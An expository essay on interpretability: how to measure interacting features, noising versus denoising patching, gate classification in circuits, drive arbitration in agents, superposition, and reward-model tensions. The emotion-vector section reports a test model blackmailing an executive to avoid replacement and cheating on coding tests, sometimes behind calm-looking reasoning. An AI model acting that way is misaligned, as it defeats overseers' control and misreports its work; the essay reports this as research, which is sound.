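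Removing all three features together usually had a much smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For triplets from a single biological pathway, the joint effect was on average 0.59 of the sum, compared with 0.74 for pairs. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum and only 7 were larger. Kendiukhov took this as evidence of deep redundancy and concluded that the model has no gates that require several features at once.

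But the experiment set features to zero, so it measured losses. In a perfect three-way AND gate, removing any one feature would reduce the output by 1, and so would removing all three, so the joint effect would be 1/3 of the sum of the single effects. If the features were perfect substitutes, removing any one would have no effect, while removing all three would have a large one. A joint effect smaller than the sum therefore suggests that the features depend on one another, or that their targets cannot drop below some floor. It is poor evidence that the features substitute for one another.

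The study also found that once two features were gone, removing the third usually changed very little. This again suggests a chain, which would already have been broken by then. If the features were substitutes, the last removal should matter most. A chain is plausible because each triplet had one feature in each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features could feed the later ones.

Another weakness of the ratio is that it adds up the sizes of the separate effects and ignores their direction. Suppose that removing one feature raises a target by 0.6, removing another lowers it by 0.2, and the effects add perfectly. The joint effect is 0.4 and the sum of the sizes is 0.8, so the ratio is 0.5 and the features seem to overlap even though they are perfectly additive. Kendiukhov also gives the signed three-way formula, which avoids this problem, but uses the ratio to classify the effects. The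 study clearly shows that the effects of the separate removals overstate the effect of the joint one. Several arrangements could explain that, and redundancy is among the less likely.

### Breaking a working run and repairing a broken one

Activation patching can add or remove a component's influence. Researchers need a *clean* input that produces the behaviour and a similar *corrupted* input that doesn't. In *noising*, they copy values from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks the behaviour. In *denoising*, they copy values from the clean run into the corrupted one and see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these are different experiments and can find different components.

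For the AND agent, the clean run has both hunger and visible food, and the corrupted run has neither. Noising either signal stops the approach, which shows that both matter. Denoising just one has no effect because the other is still missing, so a researcher who used only this method would conclude that neither signal matters. For the OR agent, noising one signal doesn't reveal its importance. If we corrupt the sight of the predator, the agent still hears it and flees.

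| Agent | Effect of noising one part | Effect of denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two components, the effects of patching component 1 are

noising: v(12) − v(2)
denoising: v(1) − v(none).

The noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the interaction, and the average of the two effects is the Shapley value. Running both experiments on one of the two components is therefore enough to calculate the interaction, as long as patching has no side effects.

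In a transformer, AND-like arrangements can arise when a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR-like arrangements when parallel components do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND-like case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted input consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary, while denoising finds only the neuron.

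The neuron's clean output is enough by itself to bring back the behaviour because it already contains the results of everything earlier in the circuit. In general, a successful denoising experiment on a late component reveals little about which earlier components matter. Patching single connections helps identify them. In the imaginary circuit, restoring just two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, brings back the behaviour.

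Patching single connections, known as *path patching*, also helps to identify modulators. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies or weakens it. Replacing whole components can give the same results in both cases, but path patching can find the direct connection from A to the output, which exists only in the second case.

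Patching can still miss a modulator that has the same value in both runs, because it traces only the differences between two inputs. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's will not find the components that make the answer a country. By the same reasoning, if a robot's battery is low in both runs, swapping the battery signal between them changes nothing, even though that signal may double the robot's pull towards light. Finding the signal requires two runs with different battery levels.

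*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch shows that changing certain components changes the behaviour, but not that those components are the mechanism, because others might work equally well. Whether a component was necessary on a given occasion also depends on what else we hold fixed. If the OR agent both saw and heard a predator, it would still have fled without the sight, unless we also removed the sound. The paper recommends running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards answering such questions.

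### Sorting a circuit into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two kinds of patching to classify a circuit's connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, according to how a component combines its inputs. Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising, so they find AND and ADDER gates but miss all or part of each OR gate.

Their toy transformer shows how little the gates need to differ. Two attention heads each output 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. A final unit receives their sum, x, and computes

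AND: max(0, x − 1)
OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

One head can reach the AND unit's threshold but not exceed it. One head is enough to reach the OR unit's ceiling. The ADDER unit passes on the sum, and one head's output is 1.5 so that the two contributions differ.

How a noising method handles an OR gate depends on how it searches. ACDC, a greedy method, tests connections one at a time and permanently discards those that seem not to matter. It discards whichever OR input it tests first, because the other input is enough to keep the gate on, and then keeps the other because no substitute remains. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, and it also keeps only one of the two inputs, depending on its starting values. EAP estimates the effect of each connection while leaving all the others intact, so it finds neither input. With denoising, the three methods fail on AND gates in the same ways.

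Chen and colleagues therefore ran each method with both noising and denoising. They classified connections that appeared only with noising as AND, only with denoising as OR, and with both as ADDER. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such work. In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

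They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The single removals are weak evidence because the classification already depended on what happens when one input changes, but the method hadn't used paired removals, so they are a better test.

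The combined method also found more of the circuit. Across three language tasks and for circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 30 times from different random starts, the combined circuits also varied less from run to run than the noising circuits. For EdgePruning at 5,000 connections on the "Mary" task, two noising circuits differed by about 510 more connections on average than two combined circuits did. An explanation is incomplete if it names only one of two interchangeable inputs and which one it names depends on the random start.

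AND gates usually joined inputs with different functions. For example, one type of head needed signals both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that pass on the previous word. OR gates nearly always joined several heads with the same function. ADDER gates often combined results from early and late layers, and contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates did. So, at least for this small model and these tasks, a sum still describes much of what reaches the output.

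The number of gates of each kind in a circuit is less certain. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER connections, so the proportions partly reflect the search method. If the noising circuit is much larger than the other circuit, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues gave both circuits the same number of connections to avoid this, which worked reasonably well in their tests but is a convention. They acknowledge that their combined circuits reproduced the model's normal output about as well as noising circuits did; the benefit of combining them is in predicting what happens when something breaks.

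The gate labels can also help predict whether two tasks will interfere. Circuits that share a component don't necessarily conflict, because one of the tasks may have another component that can do the same job. To account for this, Chen, Chen and colleagues translated each circuit into logical conditions and counted the conditions in the smallest group that could not all be met together (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026).

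### Removing many combinations

Neuroscientists met the same problem in studies of brain damage, where one region can make up for the loss of another. Keinan and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*. Researchers disable many combinations of elements, measure the system's performance each time, and calculate each element's Shapley value. When there are too many combinations to try, they estimate the values from a sample.

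The method can also measure interactions. It compares the contribution of a pair, treated as a single element, with the sum of each member's contribution when the other is permanently disabled. In a system with two elements, the result is the interaction I(12). In a larger system, it is an average over the states of all the other elements, so an interaction that is positive in some states and negative in others may appear to be zero.

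Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, compared removing elements one at a time with removing many at once in a small network that played an arcade game. Single removals gave a biased picture of what the elements contributed and missed some contributions that multiple removals revealed. Even so, the AND and OR agents show why a list of Shapley values should come with at least the larger pairwise interactions.

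### Modulators in small nervous systems

*Neuromodulators* are chemicals that change how easily nerve cells fire and how strongly they affect one another. Eve Marder has studied them in a cluster of about 30 nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In *Neuromodulation of Neuronal Circuits* (2012), she reviews evidence that the same cells and connections can produce different rhythms depending on which modulators are present. Some cells switch from one rhythm to another.

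Cornelia Bargmann drew a broader conclusion in *Beyond the Connectome* (2012), a review that also covers worms, flies and the retina. She argued that a complete map of connections contains several possible circuits, only some of which are active at any time. It is as if a chemical could change the strength of the wires in one of Braitenberg's carts while the cart was driving. The wiring diagram would still be correct, but predicting the cart's path would also require knowing how much of the chemical was present.

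A single ablation study can't establish a cell's role in every state, because a cell that seems irrelevant under one modulator may be essential under another. A claim about what the cell does should therefore specify the state in which researchers tested it.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found a gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model answers a factual question. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

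To trace the difference, they built a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but uses features that are easier to interpret, and mapped how those features influenced one another. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and topics, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and so allow the model to answer.

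A simple causal chain from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" would explain which sport the model names, but not why it names one instead of refusing. The Batkin question also activated features that promote naming a sport, but the refusal features outweighed them. In this simplified circuit, recognising a name allows the model to answer by suppressing its default refusal, so recognition would not affect whether it answers if someone had already disabled the refusal features.

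Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing features in the original model. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The same gate may explain some fabricated answers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model refuse. Apparently the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the answer.

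Some results did not fit this explanation. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the circuits they describe come from those successes. The direction of the gate is fairly well supported, since they could push the model both ways, but this circuit alone is unlikely to be enough to predict how often the model will refuse.

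### Steering with emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes internal states that affect many behaviours at once. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activation pattern typical of each emotion. These patterns, called *emotion vectors*, are steering vectors. Each is named after the emotion in its stories, and the name does not imply that the model feels anything.

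The vectors respond to the situation. When researchers raised the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking towards a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. But unlike a low battery or a hormone, these states mostly don't persist. They represent the emotion relevant to what the model is currently reading or writing, so while it writes a story they may follow a character's emotions.

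In one set of tests, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across such scenarios, although the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also raised the rate, so nervousness seems to have acted as a restraint.

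In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the same "desperate" vector made the model cheat on the tests more often, and the same "calm" vector made it cheat less often. Weakening "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" sometimes led to cheating with written reasoning that looked composed, so an observer who relied on it would have missed the state that was pushing the model towards cheating.

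These experiments show that the vectors affect behaviour, but either a modulator or an additive drive could produce the changes. The "desperate" vector might amplify the pull of avoiding replacement, or it might add the same push towards blackmail whatever the model stands to lose. Researchers could test this by applying the same amount of steering in scenarios with and without the threat of replacement, then comparing the changes in logit margin. A larger change under threat would be an interaction.

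"Anger" had an effect that rose and then fell. Moderate steering increased blackmail. With strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed the leverage that blackmail depends on. It is tempting to conclude that anger changes its role at high strength, but the pattern could arise without any interaction in the logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering of strength a gives three options these logits:

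do neither: 0
blackmail: −1.25 + a
tell everyone: −6 + 3a

The probability of blackmail is 22 per cent at a = 0, rises to 51 per cent at a = 2 and falls to 4 per cent at a = 4. Anger pushes towards blackmail by the same amount at every step, but it pushes three times as hard towards telling everyone, which eventually becomes the most likely outcome. Nobody has shown that this happens in Claude. One way to check would be to measure all three outcomes at several steering strengths. If the pushes add, the log-odds between any two outcomes should change linearly with steering strength.

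## Drives that compete for a single action

A zebra may be short of food and water while a predator waits nearby. It can graze, walk to the water hole or stand still, but it can do only one at a time. *Computational mechanisms for action selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) uses this animal to introduce *action selection*, the problem of choosing one action at each moment from those available. *Arbitration* is the step that turns the scores of several drives into that one action.

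*Natural action selection modeling* lists what a brain would need to choose between competing actions: signals about the body and its surroundings, some measure of each action's urgency, a way to resolve conflicts, and an output that lets the winning action through and blocks the others. It is still an open question whether brains have a specialised mechanism for this. In an artificial agent, the designer picks the rule for resolving conflicts, and the same drives can produce different behaviour under different rules.

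### Three arbitration rules

Suppose that A is feeding in the open, B is hiding in a burrow and C is feeding at the edge of cover. Two drives score them as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Safety | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 14 |

An agent that adds the scores picks C. If the agent instead follows only the drive with the highest single score, the two drives tie at 10, and it picks A or B depending on how it breaks ties.

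Mark Humphrys proposed another rule in the 1990s. Each drive is a separate Q-learner with its own reward, and it bids for control of the body. As Humphrys, in *Action Selection in a hypothetical house robot*, pointed out, Q-values contain more than a ranking of actions. They also show how much a drive loses when the agent does something else, and so where it can compromise cheaply. In Humphrys (1995), *W-learning*, the bid is based on this loss:

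W_i = Q_i(a_i) − Q_i(a_k),

where a_i is the action that drive i scores highest and a_k is the action of the drive now in control. The drive that stands to lose most is the likeliest to win. In the table both drives would lose 10, so W-learning also ends in a tie between A and B.

The rules can pick different actions when the drive with the highest score has little to lose. Suppose food now scores A at 11 and B at 9. Food has the highest single score, so the strongest-drive rule picks A. But food would lose only 2 if the agent hid, while safety would lose 10 if the agent fed in the open, so W-learning picks B.

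With two drives, W-learning has a simple relation to adding. Write F for the food scores and S for the safety scores. Food wins when

F(A) − F(B) > S(B) − S(A),

which rearranges to F(A) + S(A) > F(B) + S(B). W-learning therefore picks whichever of the two top actions has the higher sum. It departs from adding only when some third action, such as C, beats them both.

With three drives, the winner can depend on which drive was in control at the start. Let the zebra's losses be:

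| Loss to | if it grazes | if it drinks | if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Thirst | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a simplified version of the procedure, the drive in control keeps its bid until another drive's loss exceeds it. If hunger starts in control with a bid of 0, thirst is losing 5 and takes over with a bid of 5. Neither hunger's loss of 3 nor safety's loss of 2 exceeds that bid, so the zebra drinks. If safety starts in control, hunger is losing 6 and takes over with a bid of 6. Thirst then loses only 5, so hunger keeps control and the zebra grazes. An explanation of the grazing would need both the scores and the history of the contest.

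Humphrys described W-learning in his thesis as a "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness" strategy, where "unhappiness" is the loss defined above. In the zebra example, W-learning can miss that target by choosing grazing, which has a worst loss of 5, over drinking, which has a worst loss of 3. An agent that applied the principle directly to every action would also pick C in the first example, because C's worst loss is 3 instead of 10. Many other rules are possible, and Humphrys (1996) compared eight in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*.

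### An action that neither drive favours

C is a *compromise action*: each drive alone would choose something else, but the two together choose C. This makes it hard to complete the sentence "it did C because of ...". The obvious test is to weaken or remove each drive and see what the agent does:

| Change | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 14 | C |
| Remove food | 0 | 10 | 7 | B |
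| Remove safety | 10 | 0 | 7 | A |
| Halve food | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | C |
| Halve safety | 10 | 5 | 10.5 | C |

Removing either drive abolishes C, so the choice of C behaves like an AND gate with an interaction of +1, even though the scores behind it are additive. C wins as long as the multiplier on food stays between 3/7 and 7/3, and outside that range the choice jumps to B or A. A researcher who halved each drive in turn would therefore see no change and might decide that neither mattered.

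An accurate answer has to say which action C is being compared with. The agent chose C over A because of safety, where C scores 7 points higher, which outweighs its 3-point disadvantage on food. It chose C over B because of food, where C's advantage outweighs its disadvantage on safety. The bars for decomposed Q-values work well here because they already compare actions two at a time.

Knowing what each drive would choose alone isn't enough to predict the compromise. If both drives scored C at 4 instead of 7, removing either drive would still leave the other choosing the same action as before. But the sum for C would be 8, so the agent with both drives would never choose it. To tell these agents apart, a researcher needs each drive's score for every action, including those it ranks second or third. An observer without the scores could easily and wrongly conclude that the first agent has a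 separate liking for the edge of cover.

An agent can make compromises of this kind only if it arbitrates between drives late. According to the Psychology Wiki, Tyrrell developed a layered network that he named a *free-flow hierarchy*. In such a design, the drives pass their preferences down to the individual actions, and the agent chooses only at that level. In a strict hierarchy, the agent first selects a drive and then selects the action that drive prefers, so the losing drive's 7 for C never counts. The agent misses some good actions this way, but its behavior is easier to explain, because "it fed because hunger was in control" is literally true.

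Compromise between drives isn't always worthwhile. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, Bryson reported that a hierarchical system outperformed fully parallel ones in Tyrrell's own simulated world, which has many conflicting goals. Bryson compared whole systems, so the result doesn't show what compromise alone contributed, but it shows that an agent can do well without weighing every drive before every action.

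### One network or four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent with several needs learns better as one network or as several. Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources. Each resource raised one internal level, comparable to water or blood sugar. All four levels started at 0.5 and fell slowly over time. The agent had to raise them to 5 and keep them there, learning during a single run of 30,000 steps. If it stayed beside one resource, the other three levels kept falling.

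The *monolithic* agent had one network, with a single reward for reducing the overall deviation from the targets. The *modular* agent had four networks, each with a reward for only one level. It added their Q-values for each possible move and chose the move with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular agent had no advantage in size.

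Learning agents usually need a period of random action at the start, or they settle too early on a poor habit. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent improved as the period grew. With 1 step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best monolithic agents did with any period. The researchers propose that acting on one drive provides exploration for the others. When thirst determines a move, the food network can learn about a place that the agent would not have visited in search of food.

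Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, higher than the agent had ever encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the monolithic agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

That second result is weaker evidence for modularity than it looks, because the agents also had different reward formulas. Each module was trained to reduce d², where d is a level's distance from its target. The monolithic agent was trained to reduce the square root of the sum of all four d⁴. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target and contributes 50,625 to that sum. Correcting an error of 1 in another level lowers the total from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002, while the module for that level would receive 1. Under the published formula, the fixed level nearly eliminated the monolithic agent's incentive to regulate the others.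 Rewarding the monolithic agent with the sum of the modules' rewards would have made the comparison fairer.

In a later *PNAS* paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the team tested a wider range of simulated environments. They again found that modular agents explored without added randomness and coped better with change. The modular agents also kept their levels under control as the number of needs grew. In supporting analysis, the team traced the last two advantages to the built-in exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

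These results concern how well the agents learned and performed, and neither paper reports testing whether modular agents are easier to explain. The design does have two advantages for explanation. It gives a labelled score for every need and every action, and researchers can switch off one need's network without changing the others.

The labels can mislead, however. Every module in the 2022 agent received all four levels as input, so the "water" scores could change with hunger. Each module also learned as though it would make every later choice, so its scores, like those of the HRA agents, can be wrong about what will happen next. If the drives explore for one another, each module's scores also depend on where the others took the agent during training.

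*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the sub-agents as competing when the agent selects an action. The word "competing" can mislead, because in the 2022 design the agent adds the four modules' scores and no module ever wins control. The agent can therefore take a compromise action that ranks second in all four modules.

### A remembered fact against a sentence in the prompt

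Language models also choose one option at a time, and the mechanisms behind the choice are not labelled. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) made two of them compete, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continues with "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies from the prompt. GPT-2 small favoured the copied word in 96 per cent of 10,000 such prompts.

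To find where the copied word gained its lead, the team used *logit inspection*, which converts each component's output into logits separately to measure how much it adds to "Google" and to "Apple". The method can mislead, especially in early layers. In GPT-2, it showed almost no difference between the two words in the first five layers, then a growing lead for the copied word. Attention heads contributed more to this lead than the layers of neurons.

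Most of the effect came from a few heads. For example, two of the twelve heads in layer 9 supplied 65 per cent of that layer's contribution towards the copied word. Two other heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, supplied about 70 per cent of the whole network's contribution towards the fact.

Those two heads attended mainly to "Google", the false word in the prompt, and lowered its logit. They did not favour the fact by recalling it, and their effect on "Apple" was below the average for their layers. When the team ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. The explanation "it said Apple because it remembered the fact" therefore omits an essential part of the process, because other components also had to suppress "Google".

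The team then strengthened the suppression directly by multiplying the attention that these two heads paid to the false word by 5, a method called *attention modification*. Attending more to "Google" made the model less likely to output it. The factual share in GPT-2 rose from 4 to 50 per cent, although the intervention changed only 2 of 33,264 attention values. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with about 60 times as many parameters, boosting three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent. The team chose the multiplier from four candidates because it produced the most factual answers, so these figures are for the best of the four.

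The models chose the true word more often when it was closer in meaning to the false one. Larger models leaned further towards the true word at every level of similarity.

### What the replication found

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts whose facts the model knew. But without the false sentence, GPT-2's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, while Pythia's was correct for 9,137.

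With the prompts properly filtered, most of the account held for both models. Attention heads still mattered more than layers of neurons, a few heads dominated, and the heads that favoured the fact still did so by suppressing the copied word. Boosting L10H7 and L11H10 raised GPT-2's share of factual answers from 5 to 46 per cent. The claim that the early layers hold the fact mainly at the position of the subject ("iPhone") failed on Pythia.

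The account also transferred poorly to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of about Pythia's size. Only one head stood out as favouring the copied word. Disabling it, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the factual share only from 15 to 22 per cent. About half of each word's final logit appeared in the last layer. Either the contest in Llama is spread over many components or logit inspection misses the ones that matter, and the experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

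Dotsinski and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 was simply completing a repeated sentence, whatever "Redefine" meant. They replaced that word with others, and in a separate test replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). The table gives their factual shares, as a percentage of the answers that were either the fact or the copied word. The last column converts them into changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of factual to copied answers:

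| Prompt | Before boosting | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 2 | 31 | 29 | 3.1 |
| "Fact Check" | 3 | 32 | 29 | 2.6 |
| "Redefine" | 5 | 46 | 41 | 2.8 |
| "Validate" | 6 | 50 | 44 | 2.7 |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50 | 94 | 44 | 2.8 |

Asking a question favored the factual answer about as much as boosting the heads did, and it required no access to the model's internals. This supports the suspicion that repetition caused much of the copying.

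Dotsinski and colleagues also concluded that the effect of boosting depends largely on the opening word. That is true when the effect is measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the gain is nearly the same in every row. The wording and the heads therefore seem to act much like two additive drives, and most of the apparent dependence comes from the scale. This check is rough because it uses totals for whole sets of prompts and because the question set contained somewhat different prompts.

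The 94 per cent figure also leaves out answers that were neither the fact nor the copied word. Before boosting, the 4,329 question prompts produced 2,158 factual and 2,171 copied answers. Afterwards they produced 2,751 factual answers, 175 copied ones and about 1,400 of neither kind. As a share of all prompts, copied answers fell from 50 to 4 per cent, but factual answers rose only from 50 to 64 per cent. We should expect this from heads that suppress the copied word without promoting the fact, since a third word then often becomes the answer.

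The results also depended on the prompts' subject matter. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics. Boosting the two heads put the fact ahead in those categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but the copied word stayed ahead in all the others. In prompts about the arts or about law and government, somewhat different heads contributed most. A test on a second dataset, which covers more of those subjects, showed smaller gains for most of them, but only 228 of its prompts remained after filtering.

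Nearly all the prompts about vehicles and electronics required the model to name the company that made a product, and the product's name usually began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can complete "Honda Aviator was developed by" by copying "Honda" from the prompt, without using memory. In much of the dataset, then, the apparent contest between memory and copying may have been between two words that the model could copy.

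## Drives that share the same neurons and directions

The four-network agent had a separate network for each need, and in GPT-2 a few attention heads were mainly responsible for suppressing the copied word. A trained network may not have a separate part for each drive. If so, removing one drive also alters others.

Many neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat each feature a network represents as a direction in its activation space, so the network's state is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at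 right angles. As a result, one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, because rare features seldom interfere with one another.

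Such networks can learn to arrange five directions in a pentagon, A to E in order, each 72 degrees from the next. If A alone is active with strength 1, a reading along B gives 0.31, which the network can discard with a threshold. But if A and C are both active with strength 1, their sum points along B, and the readings are 0.62 for B and only 0.19 for each of A and C. B alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same state, so neither later parts of the network nor a researcher who looks only at that state can distinguish the two cases.

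Superposition therefore does little harm to features that rarely occur together, but much more to drives that act at the same time. In a note they describe as very preliminary, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network on two groups of features that never occurred together. The overlaps between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were large and negative. If bigger networks behave similarly, two drives that were rarely active together in training could interfere badly in the first situation that activates both. This is an extrapolation from toy networks, but it is a reason to test drives on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

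### What an overlap does to a measurement

The *cosine* of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that two drives have directions u and v, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6. If the drives have strengths a and b, then

reading along u = a + 0.6b
reading along v = b + 0.6a.

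With one unit of each drive, both readings are 1.6. Adding another unit of the first drive raises the reading along u by 1 and the reading along v by 0.6. So strengthening one drive also strengthens the other, at least for any later component that reads along these directions.

The effects still add, so each reading is a plain sum and the interaction formula gives zero. But a researcher who labels the reading along u as the strength of the first drive will overestimate that strength by 60 per cent.

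Ablating the first drive can also remove part of the second. If researchers subtract everything that lies along u, the reading along v falls from 1.6 to 0.64. Without the first drive it should have been 1, so the subtraction has removed 36 per cent of the second drive.

With only two drives and known directions, we can correct for the overlap:

a = (reading along u − 0.6 × reading along v) / (1 − 0.6²).

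Here that gives 0.64/0.64 = 1, the correct value. A later layer can do the same arithmetic with its weights by reading along a direction at right angles to v. So an overlap between two directions doesn't prove that the drives interfere, because interference also depends on how the rest of the network reads them. No such correction exists for the pentagon, because two numbers aren't enough to determine five arbitrary strengths.

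Connections between features have the same problem. Suppose researchers have found the right features and measure a connection from one for danger to one for stopping. Olah and colleagues point out that such a connection may be only a by-product of the overlap, and they call these by-products *interference weights*. In their first toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, two separately trained networks had matching real connections but different interference weights. Discarding small connections could remove real ones and leave spurious ones, because the two overlapped in size in a more realistic toy model. Testing every connection would be impractical in a large model.

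### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a network that scores responses to prompts. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. When people want responses to be both helpful and cautious, a single reward model has to account for both.

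In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each language model on examples of helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random starts for each type of training data. They tested the reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks.

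The models trained for one objective behaved almost like blanket rules. One test, XSTest, includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse and innocent ones that merely contain alarming words. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each kind of reward model preferred the right response, before and after an ablation described below:

| Trained for | Should refuse: before | after | Should answer: before | after |
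|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 71.2 | 5.8 | 32.8 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 70.1 |
| Both | 86.1 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 61.0 |

The mixed models averaged 75 per cent across the two "before" columns, while the specialists averaged 51 and 52, so only the mixed models distinguished the two kinds of request well. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the mixed models often did worse than the better of the two specialists, which is true within each column.

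The paper also measures *retention*. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, this is the share that the mixed model also got right. It averaged .62 on harmlessness tasks and .57 on helpfulness tasks. Retention was above .9 on some easy comparisons of ordinary answers and about .24 on some items designed to make a bad answer look good. A mixed model whose successes were unrelated to the specialists' would, on average, have a retention equal to its own accuracy. The mixed models' accuracy was 61 per cent on the harmlessness tasks and 50 per cent on the helpfulness tasks, so retention adds little information beyond accuracy and isn't separate evidence of heavy losses.

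Model size may strongly affect this conflict. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, mixed models from the SmolLM2 family scored 6 points below the average of their two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. More room for separate directions could explain this trend, but so could other improvements that come with size. The three GPT-2 models showed no steady trend. These results don't establish that the conflict is as strong in the much larger models that companies now use.

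### Which neurons did the work

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons behind each objective in the model trained on it. They averaged each neuron's activation over texts for that objective and selected the 10 per cent with the highest averages. Setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points in the harmlessness models, and on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points in the helpfulness models. Each model improved somewhat on the other objective's tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that the neurons promote their own objective and often inhibit the opposing one.

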